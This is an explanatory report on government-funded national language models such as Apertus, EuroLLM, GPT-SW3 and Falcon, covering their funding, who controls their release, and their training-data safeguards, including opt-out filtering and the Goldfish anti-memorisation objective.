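# Government-funded national foundation models and their safety practices

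## What are government-funded national foundation models?

A government-funded national foundation model is a general-purpose AI model that a state or the European Union has funded with money or time on a public supercomputer, usually to serve the country's own languages and institutions. Switzerland has Apertus, Sweden has GPT-SW3 and the United Arab Emirates has Falcon. The EU has funded EuroLLM, which belongs to no single country. All four write text, as ChatGPT does, and their developers have put them online for download. They are called "foundation" models because others can build on them, whereas ChatGPT is a finished product. In Swissinfo's *has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (2026), Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus community, presents Apertus as something that companies, institutions and researchers adapt to their own needs.

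### How a language model comes about

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Training starts from a very large body of text and penalises the model whenever it gave a low probability to the token that really came next. For a text of $n$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$ the penalty is

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

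The computer then slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model to reduce $L$, and repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. These numbers are called weights or parameters, and a "70B" model has 70 billion of them. For practical purposes the weights are the model, because anyone who has the file containing them can run the model and continue training it.

Pretraining is the first stage and by far the longest. The technical report *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) describes three phases, each using better text than the one before. The team trained the model on 3.6 trillion tokens in the first phase and 400 billion in the second. The model card (the page that accompanies the download), utter-project's *EuroLLM 22B*, lists 100 billion for the third. Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. If asked a question, it may well reply with more questions, because lists of questions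 are common on the web.

A separate EU-backed consortium trained Prelude 9B on about 10 trillion tokens and released it without teaching it to follow instructions or refuse requests. OpenEuroLLM's announcement, *Prelude 9B*, warns against using the model as a chatbot without further training and safeguards.

Post-training turns a base model into an instruct model, one that answers users. The EuroLLM team did this by training on about 10.6 million example exchanges, going through the full set five times. The penalty is the same $L$ as before, but they counted it only on the tokens of the answer, so the model learns to produce answers like those in the examples. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), the report on the first version of Apertus, describes a further step called preference alignment, which pushes the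 model towards the better of several possible answers. Refusals, tone and the handling of controversial topics mostly come from post-training. Developers often publish both the base and instruct models under the same name, but a safety score for the instruct model is very weak evidence about the base model.

### What "open" means

*GPT-SW3* (Ekgren, Cuba Gyllensten and colleagues, 2023) calls a model open if the public can download its weights, which most people now call open-weight. Hernández-Cano and colleagues complain that developers of open-weight models often reveal little about the training data beyond the number of tokens. A fully open model comes with its weights, its training code, and either its data or the means to rebuild the data. The Swiss AI Initiative, the programme behind Apertus, also publishes the principles that are supposed to govern the model's answers.

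Openness is a matter of degree. The EuroLLM team released base and instruct models, the web text used in pretraining, the instruction examples and the code, far more than most companies release. But the European Open Source AI Index, an outside project that checks such releases item by item, found no datasheet (a standard description of a dataset) for EuroLLM-22B.

Anyone who holds a model's weights can train it to stop refusing requests, whether the model is open-weight or fully open. Releasing the weights therefore creates most of the added risk of misuse. Releasing the data and code as well adds little to that risk and provides most of the benefit to auditors, because it lets outsiders check what went into the model.

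### Three forms of public support

ETH Zurich and EPFL, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, build Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. They trained the first version on up to 4,096 graphics processors of the centre's Alps supercomputer in Lugano. The centre's release notice, CSCS (2026), names two EPFL professors and an ETH Zurich scientist as joint leads. The telecoms company Swisscom is a strategic partner, but public institutions employ the scientists and own the computer.

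EuroLLM is funded by grants to a consortium. Its website, EuroLLM, credits a research contract under Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, and a separate grant of computing time from EuroHPC, the body that coordinates Europe's public supercomputers. The second grant let the team use 400 Nvidia H100 processors on MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona. The partners include universities in Lisbon, Edinburgh, Paris and Amsterdam, and companies such as Unbabel, Naver Labs and Aveni, so public money for a consortium can pay for work inside private firms. In newer projects, a firm may lead the consortium. Pala (2026), in *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model*, reports that in June 2026 the European Commission picked a consortium called EUROPA, led by the Italian company Domyn, to build a model with more than 400 billion parameters.

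Falcon belongs to the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), the state-owned applied research arm of Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council. A government body therefore trains the model and sets the terms for its use, rather than giving a grant to an outside applicant.

GPT-SW3 does not fit neatly into any of these arrangements. AI Sweden, the country's national centre for applied AI, developed it with the research institute RISE, using money from public sources and private foundations. The project was also much smaller, using 160 older processors for a total that the team roughly estimated at 560,000 processor-hours.

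### The models and their versions

The table lists the four main models, where B means billion and T means trillion. Its entries are based on the developers' own documents, including the model card for the current Swiss model, Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B*. Apache 2.0 is a standard software licence that allows nearly any use, including commercial use.

| Model and current version | Country and developer | Funder | Sizes | Training tokens | Languages | Release | Licence |
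|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 | Switzerland: ETH Zurich, EPFL, CSCS | Swiss public research institutes and their supercomputer | 8B, 70B | 19T (8B), 17T (70B) | 1,811 in the pretraining text of version 1 | 24 July 2026 | Apache 2.0 plus an acceptable use policy |
| EuroLLM-22B | EU: consortium of universities and companies | European Union | 22.6B; smaller models of 9B and 1.7B | About 4T | 35, including all 24 official EU languages | 16 December 2025 | Apache 2.0 |
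| GPT-SW3 | Sweden: AI Sweden with RISE | Public and private foundation money | Six sizes, 126M to 40B | Up to 372B, from a dataset of about 320B | Swedish, Norwegian, Danish, Icelandic, English | Paper 2023 | Permissive |
| Falcon: H1 series and Falcon-Emirati | United Arab Emirates: TII | Abu Dhabi government | 7B (Falcon-Emirati, H1R); older models up to 180B | 1T (Falcon 40B), 3.5T (Falcon 180B) | English, Arabic, European languages | A series since 2023 | Apache 2.0 for Falcon 40B; added conditions for Falcon 180B and Falcon 2 |

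Six other public models are useful for contrast.

| Model | Country and developer | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| Salamandra | Spain: Barcelona Supercomputing Center | European languages, including Catalan, Basque and Galician |
| Teuken | Germany: OpenGPT-X consortium | The 24 official EU languages |
| Minerva | Italy: Sapienza University of Rome | Italian and English |
| ALLaM | Saudi Arabia: Saudi Data and AI Authority | Arabic and English |
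| TildeOpen | Latvia: the company Tilde, with EU funding | 34 languages, with a focus on Nordic and Eastern European ones |
| SEA-LION | Singapore: AI Singapore | Southeast Asian languages |

SEA-LION fits the definition a little loosely because AI Singapore has adapted several existing models for Southeast Asia. Swissinfo reports that one of them is Apertus, so a version of Singapore's national model is now built on Switzerland's.

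Each name in these tables covers more than one model, which can mislead anyone comparing safety results. Public AI, which serves Apertus to users abroad, says in its notice *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) that version 1.5 is version 1.0 pretrained on more data, with 4 trillion tokens added for the small model and 2 trillion for the large one, on top of the original 15 trillion. Unlike version 1.0, it also accepts images and audio. According to utter-project's *EuroLLM 9B 2512*, the EuroLLM team replaced its 9B model with an improved one of almost the same name. "Falcon" covers models from 90 million to 180 billion parameters, so a test result for "Falcon" without a version number is close to useless.

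The language counts are also easy to misread. Apertus's 1,811 languages are those that occur in its pretraining text, and the team used only 149 of them to train the first version to answer users.

### Why governments pay for them

Language is the most common reason given for building these models. *EuroLLM-22B* argues that the leading models are closed or only partly open and that the fully open ones favour English, leaving many European languages poorly served. Ekgren and colleagues found no existing text collection large enough for the North Germanic languages, so they built one. The complaint is plausible, but the models often give less weight to languages other than English than their publicity suggests. Swedish makes up 35.3% of GPT-SW3's training mixture and English 23.4%. About 40% of Apertus's pretraining data is in languages other than English, which is a lot by industry standards.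 In Prelude's mixture, English, mathematics and code take up 80%, and all other languages share the rest. English also accounts for 60% of EuroLLM-22B's post-training examples. Since refusals come from post-training, a model can write decent Maltese or Estonian and still have seen very few examples of how to refuse a dangerous request in those languages.

Governments also want to keep sensitive documents under their own control. The Swiss canton of Ticino runs Apertus as an in-house translation service, which most benefits its migration office, where staff handle personal papers in many languages. Running the model in-house avoids sending these papers to a commercial provider, but Ticino could do the same with other downloadable models, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen. Damiano Binaghi of the Ticino firm Artificialy thinks the deciding advantage of Apertus is the quality of its translation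 between Switzerland's national languages.

Another reason to build a national model is to develop expertise. Ekgren and colleagues wrote their paper partly as a guide for others who want to train large models for smaller languages far from the main centres of AI. Pala reports that the European Commission wants to strengthen Europe's ability to develop advanced systems on its own infrastructure. Adapting a foreign model teaches some of the skills needed but little about pretraining, so a country that never pretrains a model will have few people who understand the process first-hand. This also matters for safety, since a regulator may want to hire such people.

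Finally, governments want to depend less on foreign firms. *Europe takes another step toward AI sovereignty with the launch of EuroLLM-22B*, the University of Edinburgh's launch notice, names OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, and warns of limited openness and uncertain availability. Once a ministry has downloaded a model, nobody else can switch it off, but developing the model can still depend on foreign technology. The EuroLLM team generated some of its mathematics data with Alibaba's Qwen models and used DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama and other models to rewrite many of its instruction examples, all on American processors. EuroLLM may have picked up some of those models' habits in answering.

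Safety, in the sense that worries researchers on advanced AI, is hardly a motive for these projects. Officials and developers talk about "trust" instead. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, used the word when discussing EUROPA, and Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich said that Apertus is about "trustworthy, transparent AI" rather than competing with the most advanced private models.

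### Four meanings of "safety"

Trust in that sense often depends on whether the developers had the right to train on the text and whether the model might reveal personal details from it. In its launch text for Apertus, Swisscom (2025) stressed Swiss data protection and copyright law and the transparency duties of the EU AI Act. Hernández-Cano and colleagues accordingly dropped web pages whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, removed personal information, and changed the training loss to stop the model from memorising passages word for word. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Swissinfo that a truly open developer will have to do without some data, and that performance suffers. These measures also do not prevent misuse, such as a user asking for help with fraud.

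Harmful or biased output refers to what a model produces for users who mean no harm, such as invented facts, stereotypes, or a bad answer to a suicidal user. Bias and toxicity tests measure this kind of failure. The safety advisory in the report on the first version of Apertus warns of hallucinations and toxic text, and tells users to test the model extensively themselves before deploying it.

Misuse involves a person who intends harm. The Apertus team's spot tests rightly separate "malicious use" from "misguided use", because the defences differ. Better training data can make a model less prejudiced, but a determined abuser will look for a jailbreak (a prompt written to get round the model's refusals) or retrain the weights. Developers also try to forbid misuse through licences. According to the *Falcon2-11B Technical Report* (2024), TII's licence for Falcon 2 is based on Apache 2.0 and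 includes an acceptable use policy. Such a policy gives the developer grounds for complaint after misuse but does not make the model harder to abuse.

Severe risks are harms on a much larger scale: substantial help with biological or chemical weapons, major cyberattacks, or an AI system that its operators can no longer control. The first two can also be misuse, but they require a model capable enough to make a difference, and whether a model refuses rude or prejudiced requests doesn't show whether it is that capable. The Apertus 1.5 card includes one relevant test, WMDP, in the same list as the bias tests. WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction or attack computer systems. The team left the scores for a later technical report.

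Today's national models are well behind the leading commercial ones. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy estimates that the first Apertus was about two years behind the best American models when it launched. That lag is a reason to expect less danger of this kind from it. EUROPA, with more than 400 billion parameters, is an attempt to close the gap.

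## Who pays for these models, and who decides about them?

Public money helped pay for Apertus, EuroLLM, GPT-SW3 and Falcon, but the bodies that paid did not always decide what happened to the finished models. A funder has the most power before training, when it can refuse money or supercomputer time. After training, the people who hold the weights can publish them at almost no cost, and nobody can then withdraw the model because others will have kept copies. Public control of a model therefore depends largely on who has a say in whether to publish the weights.

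The table shows who paid for each model and who was probably best placed to hold it back.

| Model | Money | Computer | Developer | Best placed to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | ETH Board, the two universities, partners such as Swisscom | Alps, at CSCS | ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS | Project leads, Steering Committee or the universities' executive boards |
| EuroLLM | Horizon Europe, European Research Council | MareNostrum 5, through EuroHPC | A consortium of eight members | The consortium's members |
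| GPT-SW3 | Public bodies and private foundations | Berzelius, at Linköping University | AI Sweden with RISE and WASP | AI Sweden |
| Falcon | Abu Dhabi government | Amazon's cloud, for Falcon 40B and 180B | TII | TII or its parent council |

### Apertus: a committee of professors

Switzerland supported Apertus largely by providing computing time. EPFL's September 2025 release statement, *Apertus*, puts the contribution of the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) at more than 10 million processor-hours on the Alps supercomputer. Alps has just over 10,000 AI processors, so this equals about six weeks' use of the whole machine. It is also about 18 times the processor time that the Swedish team estimated for GPT-SW3, which used older chips. But the Swiss hours were shared with other projects, including models for health, climate science and education.

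The ETH Board, which oversees ETH Zurich, EPFL and four smaller research institutes, allocated 20 million Swiss francs in cash to the Swiss AI Initiative for 2025 to 2028, according to its *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*. The two universities also contribute funds, and EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative* mentions industry partnerships and donations. The board's grant is not a lot for four years and all the initiative's projects. If an hour on Alps is worth two francs (a guess at what a cloud provider might charge), the first 10 million hours were worth as much as the whole grant. Apertus takes up a significant share of the computing time, and Oleg Lavrovsky acknowledged to Swissinfo that there is some debate about the allocation.

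Formal authority over Apertus runs from elected politicians down to a group of professors. The Swiss parliament votes on the universities' budget, and the government appoints the ETH Board. The executive boards of ETH Zurich and EPFL approved creating the Swiss National AI Institute, which now runs the Swiss AI Initiative. According to the ETH Board, researchers from the two universities fill the institute's supervisory, management and research bodies in equal numbers. That leaves little room for ministers, members of parliament or ordinary citizens.

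The Steering Committee is the most important of these bodies for Apertus. According to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Organization*, it sets the strategic direction, shapes the research areas and allocates resources. Six professors have a vote, three from each university, so neither university can outvote the other. CSCS supplies the computer but has only an observer on the committee.

EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* confirms that two of the six voters, Martin Jaggi and Antoine Bosselut, also lead the Apertus project with Imanol Schlag. Two more, Ana Klimovic and Siddhartha Mishra, headed other parts of the initiative's research in its first phase. According to an earlier description by the Swiss AI Initiative, the committee could also appoint the heads of research areas. So four of the six people who now vote on strategy and resources have run projects that depended on such votes. This is common in academic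 research, where the people who understand a project best are often the ones doing it. But it is a poor arrangement for deciding whether to hold back the initiative's flagship model, because those with the most to lose from a delay have a third of the votes.

Neither description of the committee gives anyone the job of approving a release. The committee could probably have delayed Apertus through its control of resources, and the executive boards of the two universities could presumably have ordered a halt. CSCS could have refused computing time, but only until training was finished.

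The project had access to safety expertise. The Swiss AI Initiative put Carmela Troncoso and Florian Tramèr in charge of research on security, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to bring out harmful behaviour) and privacy, and Elliott Ash and Caglar Gulcehre in charge of human-AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. All four are professors. Tramèr, Ash and Gulcehre are also among the twelve advisers whom Hernández-Cano and colleagues list in their report on the first Apertus. They may well have influenced the model, but an adviser can't stop a release. Ten of the twelve advisers work at ETH Zurich, EPFL or CSCS. The two outside advisers are from Vischer, a Swiss law firm, which fits the project's view that trust depends heavily on data protection and copyright.

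Swisscom, the strategic partner, has no seat on the committee. It contributes to the initiative, offered Apertus to its business customers from the day of release, and gave participants in a series of hackathons easy access to the model. Swisscom calls itself a deployment partner in the launch. The Swiss state owns a majority of Swisscom, so even the main industrial partner is partly public. If Swisscom had refused to host the model, it would only have inconvenienced its customers, because the developers also put the weights on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models.

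### EuroLLM: a grant to a consortium

The EuroLLM website credits the European Research Council as well as the Horizon Europe contract and the computing time from EuroHPC. The Horizon Europe money came through UTTER (Unified Transcription and Translation for Extended Reality). Judging by its name, the project was first aimed at translation and meeting tools, but it led to a flagship European language model.

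The European Open Source AI Index lists EuroLLM's developer as UTTER, which is a research project with partners and an end date, not a company or institute. Under Horizon Europe's normal rules, the partners own what they produce, so the EU paid for EuroLLM but does not own it.

EuroLLM has eight members, six of them universities or research institutes. The other two are Unbabel, a Portuguese translation firm, and Naver Labs, which belongs to the South Korean internet company Naver. Some of the project's academics also have business ties. The website names three key people: André Martins of the University of Lisbon, Alexandra Birch of the University of Edinburgh and Pierre Colombo of Université Paris-Saclay. Birch is co-founder and chief scientist of Aveni, an AI company, and Colombo is chief science officer of Equall.AI, a legal technology startup.

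These ties are less worrying than they would be for a closed model, because the Apache 2.0 licence lets any competitor use EuroLLM on the same terms as Aveni or Unbabel. The insiders gain at most a head start and a better understanding of the model. They also bring useful knowledge; Colombo's work, for example, includes AI safety. But a company that hopes to build on a model has a reason to want it published soon, and a public funder can't assume that its grant removes this interest.

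The European Commission could have refused the grant, and EuroHPC could have refused the computing time. Horizon Europe grants also require reporting, and the Commission can audit the partners' spending and cut off funding if they break the terms. These powers mostly concern money and conduct, and a spending audit does not test whether the model will help someone commit fraud. The consortium's members most likely decided whether to publish the model, and the website lists no board or officer responsible for that decision. With eight members in several countries, each could easily assume that another is handling safety.

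### OpenEuroLLM: a larger consortium with a safety promise

OpenEuroLLM, the separate EU-backed project that produced Prelude 9B, is larger and has more explicit safety goals. It lists twelve universities and research organisations, six companies and several supercomputing centres as partners. The companies include Germany's Aleph Alpha, France's LightOn, and Finland's AMD Silo AI, which the American chipmaker AMD bought in 2024. A project for European digital independence therefore includes a subsidiary of an American company, which may be sensible if the firm brings skills that the other partners lack.

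AI Sweden is also a partner in OpenEuroLLM. Jonas Lind, AI Sweden's head of language research and the contact person for GPT-SW3, was due to present the project at a conference in Gothenburg in April 2026. Some of the expertise Sweden gained from its national model has evidently moved into the European project.

The consortium aims to publish more test results in all the official EU languages, including results on AI safety and on alignment with the EU AI Act. This goal is worthwhile because refusals may well be weaker in the smaller languages. EuroLLM's website lists no comparable goal. The consortium also promises to publish its data, code and evaluation metrics, so outsiders should be able to repeat the tests.

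However, the goal sets no minimum safety standard, so the consortium could keep its promise by publishing very poor safety results alongside a model that anyone can download. Prelude 9B can't show whether the consortium will keep that promise, because it is a base model without refusal training. The promise will matter most when the consortium releases a model trained to answer users.

### GPT-SW3: public money and private philanthropy

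GPT-SW3 is only partly government-funded. The partners included AI Sweden, the state-owned institute RISE, and WASP (the Wallenberg AI, Autonomous Systems and Software Program), whose main funder is the private Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation. According to AI Sweden's web page on GPT-SW3, the team trained the models on Berzelius, a supercomputer at Linköping University. The foundation donated the money for Berzelius, so its contribution was large, whatever the exact split between public and private funds.

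AI Sweden operates within Lindholmen Science Park, a non-profit company in Gothenburg, and is not a government agency. A private foundation helped pay for the model, and no minister ran the project. A member of the Swedish parliament who wanted to know why AI Sweden had released the model would still have to ask a minister.

The Swedish case shows that a developer of this kind can hold a model back. AI Sweden first gave GPT-SW3 to selected users and opened it to everyone later, so somebody in the organisation had the authority to delay the full release and used it. The developers delayed it out of their own caution, without a formal veto from the state or the foundation, and a different team with the same funding might have released it to everyone at once.

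AI Sweden had authority over GPT-SW3 but little money for later work on it. On the model's page, AI Sweden explains that GPT-SW3 is not a product and that it lacks the resources to provide support. The funders had paid to build the model but had not provided lasting funding to run it.

### Falcon: direct government control

Falcon has the shortest chain of command, since TII belongs to Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council. Senior officials could order TII not to release a model. Falcon is also the only one of the four models that relied on a commercial computer. TII trained Falcon 40B and Falcon 180B on Amazon's cloud service, according to their model cards, so an American company could have made training difficult, although it had no control over what TII did with the weights.

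However, a government can control a model without giving the public a say. The UAE's Federal National Council is advisory, and the rulers of the emirates appoint half of its members. A citizen who objected to the release of a Falcon model would have few ways to challenge it.

The research council also has a commercial interest in Falcon, because its commercial arm, AI71, builds products on the models and benefits when they are well known. If a TII researcher had raised a safety problem shortly before a launch, the council would have had to weigh it against its own business and Abu Dhabi's reputation in AI. A government can step in when a private company faces much the same conflict, but with Falcon it would be intervening in its own project.

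### Does public money bring public control?

Public funders influenced these projects mostly in favour of publication. When the ETH Board announced its grant, it expected the researchers to open-source their models whenever possible and to align the language model with Swiss values, which it said included trustworthiness, open source and transparency. OpenEuroLLM calls its planned models "truly open". A team that withheld a finished model would have gone against the purpose of its funding and had to explain why the public had paid for something nobody could use. Public money therefore made it harder to withhold a model, whether or not anyone had the formal power to do so.

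Parliaments seem to have paid little attention to individual models, though the evidence is thin and comes only from Switzerland. The Conseil suisse de la science's *Rétrospective par sujet* (2025) lists the questions, motions and other items on education, research and innovation that came before the Swiss parliament between 27 September and 19 December 2025. None of the titles mentions Apertus, which the two federal institutes of technology had released on 2 September. Members did raise related subjects. One motion, "Ton chatbot n'est pas ton ami" ("Your chatbot is not your friend"), calls for chatbots that seem less human, and another concerns the institutes' role in helping startups grow.

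Parliament probably ignored Apertus, because no member ever had to vote for or against it. Parliament funds the universities as a whole, and the ETH Board then decided to give 20 million francs to AI. The titles on the list don't prove that parliament ignored Apertus, since a member may have raised it in the text of a motion, in a committee or during the autumn session, which ended just before the list begins.

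Citizens had some influence on how Apertus should behave but little on its release. The team surveyed Swiss residents about the Swiss AI Charter, its list of principles for the model's answers. The developers also invited feedback at hackathons, but these suited programmers and took place after the weights were public. In EPFL's release statement, Joshua Tan of Public AI compares public AI to highways, water and electricity. The comparison helps explain why a state might pay for a model. However, people who live near a planned highway can usually object before it is built, and an electricity company has a regulator, while Apertus received public funding without similar procedures.

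There is a good argument for keeping politicians away from decisions about these models. A minister who could stop a release on safety grounds could also demand flattering answers about the government, and users would have little reason to trust a model that a ministry had approved. University researchers can resist such pressure better than civil servants. On this view, the Swiss professors' independence is a strength of Apertus, and the direct control over Falcon is a reason for suspicion.

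Supporters of fully open models can add that publication is a form of accountability. Anyone can inspect the data and code of Apertus, and a journalist or a rival laboratory may find faults that a supervisory board would miss. This works well for copyright or personal data problems, which the developers can correct in the next version, but less well for misuse, because outsiders can only start inspecting once the weights are available to everyone, including abusers. The published files also don't include the reasons for releasing the model. The Swiss AI Initiative's description of the Steering Committee lists its members and powers, but has no minutes or record of votes.

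The decision to release a model can be independent of ministers without being made by the people who built it. In university medical research, doctors who want to run a trial need the consent of an ethics committee that has no stake in the result. A similar committee for models could include people from outside the developing institutions, see the safety tests before publication and give its reasons in public. It would cost very little compared with 10 million hours of supercomputer time.

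## What risks do the developers handle in the training data?

Developers handle several risks through their choice of training text, before a release committee would see the finished model. The Apertus team took more care over this than most developers and documented it well. Most of its work protects people whose writing or personal details are on the web, and it does much less to prevent misuse of the model.

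### How the Apertus team filtered its text

Hernández-Cano and colleagues started from text that anyone can obtain. Most of it came from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two large collections of web pages, and the rest included public code, mathematics pages, Wikipedia and old books. This choice excluded pirated book libraries, which some companies have allegedly used. But a page that anyone can read may still be under copyright, and some ordinary web pages contain pirated text.

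The team then removed websites whose owners had opted out. A site's robots.txt file lists the pages that its owner doesn't want automated crawlers to visit. Many owners added rules against AI crawlers only after older crawls had copied their pages, so the team applied the January 2025 versions of these files to crawls going back to 2013. It dropped every site that blocked at least one crawler on a list that included OpenAI's GPTBot. This removed only about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the multilingual ones.

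The opt-outs still have gaps. The team checked only the million English and million non-English domains that supplied the most text. If it couldn't find a robots.txt file, it kept the pages, so a newspaper that had closed and taken down its website had no way to object. It did not apply opt-outs made after January 2025. A robots.txt file also records the wishes of a website's owner, who may not be the author. If a blog copies a newspaper article, the newspaper's opt-out does not cover the copy.

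To remove some personal data, the team used search patterns to find email addresses, IP addresses and IBAN bank account numbers, and replaced each with a neutral marker. These all have a fixed format, so software can find them in hundreds of terabytes of text with little computation. Names, home addresses and descriptions of someone's illness have no such format, so they stay in. The team did not apply this step to code and mathematics, where the patterns produced too many false matches.

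The toxicity filter covered nine languages and left out about 1,800 others. For each of the nine, the team trained a classifier on text that other researchers had labelled for violence, abuse, and bias over race, gender, religion or disability. The team then removed the 5% of documents with the highest scores. Because that share is fixed, half the abusive pages would remain in a language where 10% of pages were abusive.

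The team also exempted much of the English text from the filter, including all of FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Edu, because a classifier had already selected the pages in these two collections for educational value. FineWeb-Edu supplied all the general English web text for the first 5 trillion tokens of the 70B model's training. The exemption is reasonable for insults, which are rare on educational pages, but it could let through dangerous information, since a clear lecture on how viruses become more infectious would also count as educational.

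The last step was a licence check on the post-training data. The team kept only datasets whose licences allow redistribution and commercial use, and where a dataset combined several others, it checked each of those too. It also dropped material from Reddit and Stack Exchange. In a trial on the 8B model, this check lowered the average score over 13 tests by around 6%. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 0.538 to 0.391. The model also became slightly worse at recognising veiled toxic statements (0.642 to 0.598), so the check may have made it a little less safe.

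Licence checks are weakest for text written by other models. The Apertus team used answers from Llama and Qwen models to train Apertus to prefer better responses. Meta and Alibaba have not published the training data for those models, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies trained them on pages whose owners had opted out.

### The Goldfish objective

A language model can learn to recite text it has seen many times. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), which two of the three Apertus leads co-wrote, measured this with Rouge-L. This score is the length of the longest sequence of tokens that occurs in the same order in the original and the model's output, with gaps allowed, divided by the length of the original. A perfect copy scores 1. An 8B model with ordinary training scored above 0.95 on most passages after seeing each one 128 times.

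Apertus uses a remedy from Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*. They leave some tokens out of the training penalty:

$$L_{\text{goldfish}} = -\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i=1}^{n} G_i \log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

Here $G_i$ is 0 for a token that the developers leave out of the loss and 1 for every other token, and $|G|$ is the number of ones. The model still uses the omitted tokens as context for later ones, but it isn't trained to predict them, so it has to guess when it reaches one while reciting the passage.

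The developers must leave the same tokens out of the penalty each time a passage appears. If they chose at random, the model would miss a token on one reading and learn it on the next. They therefore use a hash function, which always gives the same random-looking number for the same input. For Apertus, the hash function turns the 50 preceding tokens into a number between 0 and 1. If the number is below 1/50, the developers leave out the next token. This removed about 2% of the tokens from the penalty, or 0.3 trillion of the 15 trillion.

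For example, the sentence might be "The minister signed the letter at noon and boarded a train to Bern", with each word counted as a token and the window shortened from 50 tokens to three. If "at noon and" hashes to 0.01, which is below 0.02, training skips "boarded". Even if the page appears a hundred times, the model never learns to write "boarded" at this point. When it reproduces the sentence, it may write "returned" instead, and it then has to continue a sentence that was not in its training data.

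Suppose another website has the same sentence with a line break after "noon". The line break is also a token, so the three tokens before "boarded" are now "noon", the line break and "and". They might hash to 0.63, and the model would then learn "boarded". Training will skip other words in this second copy, but the model can learn those from the first. If the two hashes are independent, training skips the same token in both copies only once in 2,500 tokens (50 × 50). On average, a 500-token passage then has 0.2 tokens that the model can't learn from either copy, instead of 10 with one copy, so almost no protection remains.

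The long window makes Apertus more vulnerable to this, because one changed token alters the hash for the next 50 positions. Hans and colleagues recommended a window of 13 tokens and advised developers to remove trivial differences, such as unusual spaces, before hashing. Ignoring line breaks would be an easy improvement for a later version of Apertus, but the same word could still become different tokens depending on the spaces around it. With a very short window, however, the model might never learn to finish a common name, such as that of a government department.

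The Apertus team also left out far fewer tokens than Hans and colleagues, who omitted one in three or four in their main experiments. Their paper has a simple calculation that shows why this matters. Suppose a model recalls each trained token with probability 0.999 and guesses each omitted one with probability $q$. With one omission in 50, its chance of reciting 500 tokens perfectly is

$$0.999^{490} \times q^{10}.$$

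If $q$ is 0.95, as in the paper's example, the chance is about 37%, compared with 61% if training leaves nothing out. If $q$ is 0.5, the chance falls to 0.06%. So one omission in 50 can work well for a novel, where the next word is often hard to guess, but does little for a standard contract.

### The memorisation test

To test the method, Hernández-Cano and colleagues planted passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly out-of-copyright books, in the training text. They included some passages only once and others up to 128 times. After training, they gave the base models the start of each passage and compared the next 500 tokens the models generated with the original.

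Both sizes of Apertus had a Rouge-L score of about 0.18, the same as for passages they had never seen. The 70B model scored 0.178 on unseen passages and only 0.188 on those it had seen 128 times. The team noticed that the model often got stuck in loops when it always chose the most likely token, which lowers the score whether or not the model has memorized the text. When the team repeated the test with some randomness in the choice of tokens, which mostly stops the loops, the scores hardly changed. This is strong evidence that the method works for identical copies, even with so few omissions.

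Of 10,672 probes, 22 were exceptions that scored 0.7 or more, all from famous works such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution. These texts also appear across the web in many layouts, so the hash left out different tokens in different copies. The planted passages have a line break about every 21.5 tokens, which puts at least two in every 50-token window. A web copy with longer lines would therefore share almost no windows with the planted one.

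Reciting Shakespeare harms nobody, but websites also copy song lyrics, news agency reports and leaked letters in many layouts, and if Apertus recited those, it could harm their authors or subjects. A harder test would plant the same passage in the training data in several layouts and measure how many copies it takes before the model recites it.

The Goldfish objective also protects only the exact wording. A model could learn from a news article that a named person has a particular illness and repeat this in its own words. Rouge-L would not detect this, although the harm to the person's privacy would be just as great. Hans and colleagues also found that attempts to work out whether a given text was in the training data are only slightly less successful against a model trained this way than against an ordinary one.

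### EuroLLM, GPT-SW3 and Falcon

The developers of the other main models filtered mostly for quality. The EuroLLM team removed duplicates and text in the wrong language, and used a classifier to favour educational pages. This improves the model and probably also reduces abusive text, but none of these steps depends on whether a page's owner agreed to its use.

The GPT-SW3 team removed near-duplicates and repetitive or badly formatted documents. It kept text from Familjeliv and Flashback, two large Swedish discussion forums, and warned that the data could include insulting or threatening passages. Deciding how strictly to filter is difficult for developers working in a small language. Forums are among the few places with a lot of informal Swedish, and a strict filter might leave a model that can handle only the language of newspapers and government offices.

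TII built RefinedWeb, the main dataset for Falcon 40B and 180B, from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It discarded nearly 90% of the documents, many because they were duplicates or poor-quality text. It filtered out adult content by web address, partly with a blocklist of 4.6 million domains. It avoided classifiers that judge the text itself because these can introduce their own biases, for example by treating a minority's dialect as offensive. This is a fair objection to Apertus's toxicity filter. But a blocklist of domains can't remove an abusive comment from a respectable website, and TII found that RefinedWeb was about as toxic as the Pile, an older public dataset.

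TII's thorough removal of duplicates also helps reduce memorisation, since a model is less likely to reproduce a passage that appeared only once in its training data. Removing near-duplicates would particularly help the Goldfish objective, because its main weakness is differing copies of the same text.

### GPT-NL: asking permission first

The Apertus team used a page unless its owner had objected, whereas the developers of GPT-NL, a Dutch national model, set out to use text only with permission. The research organisation TNO is building GPT-NL with SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities, and the Netherlands Forensic Institute. According to the trade magazine Computable, the Dutch economics ministry made €13.5 million available.

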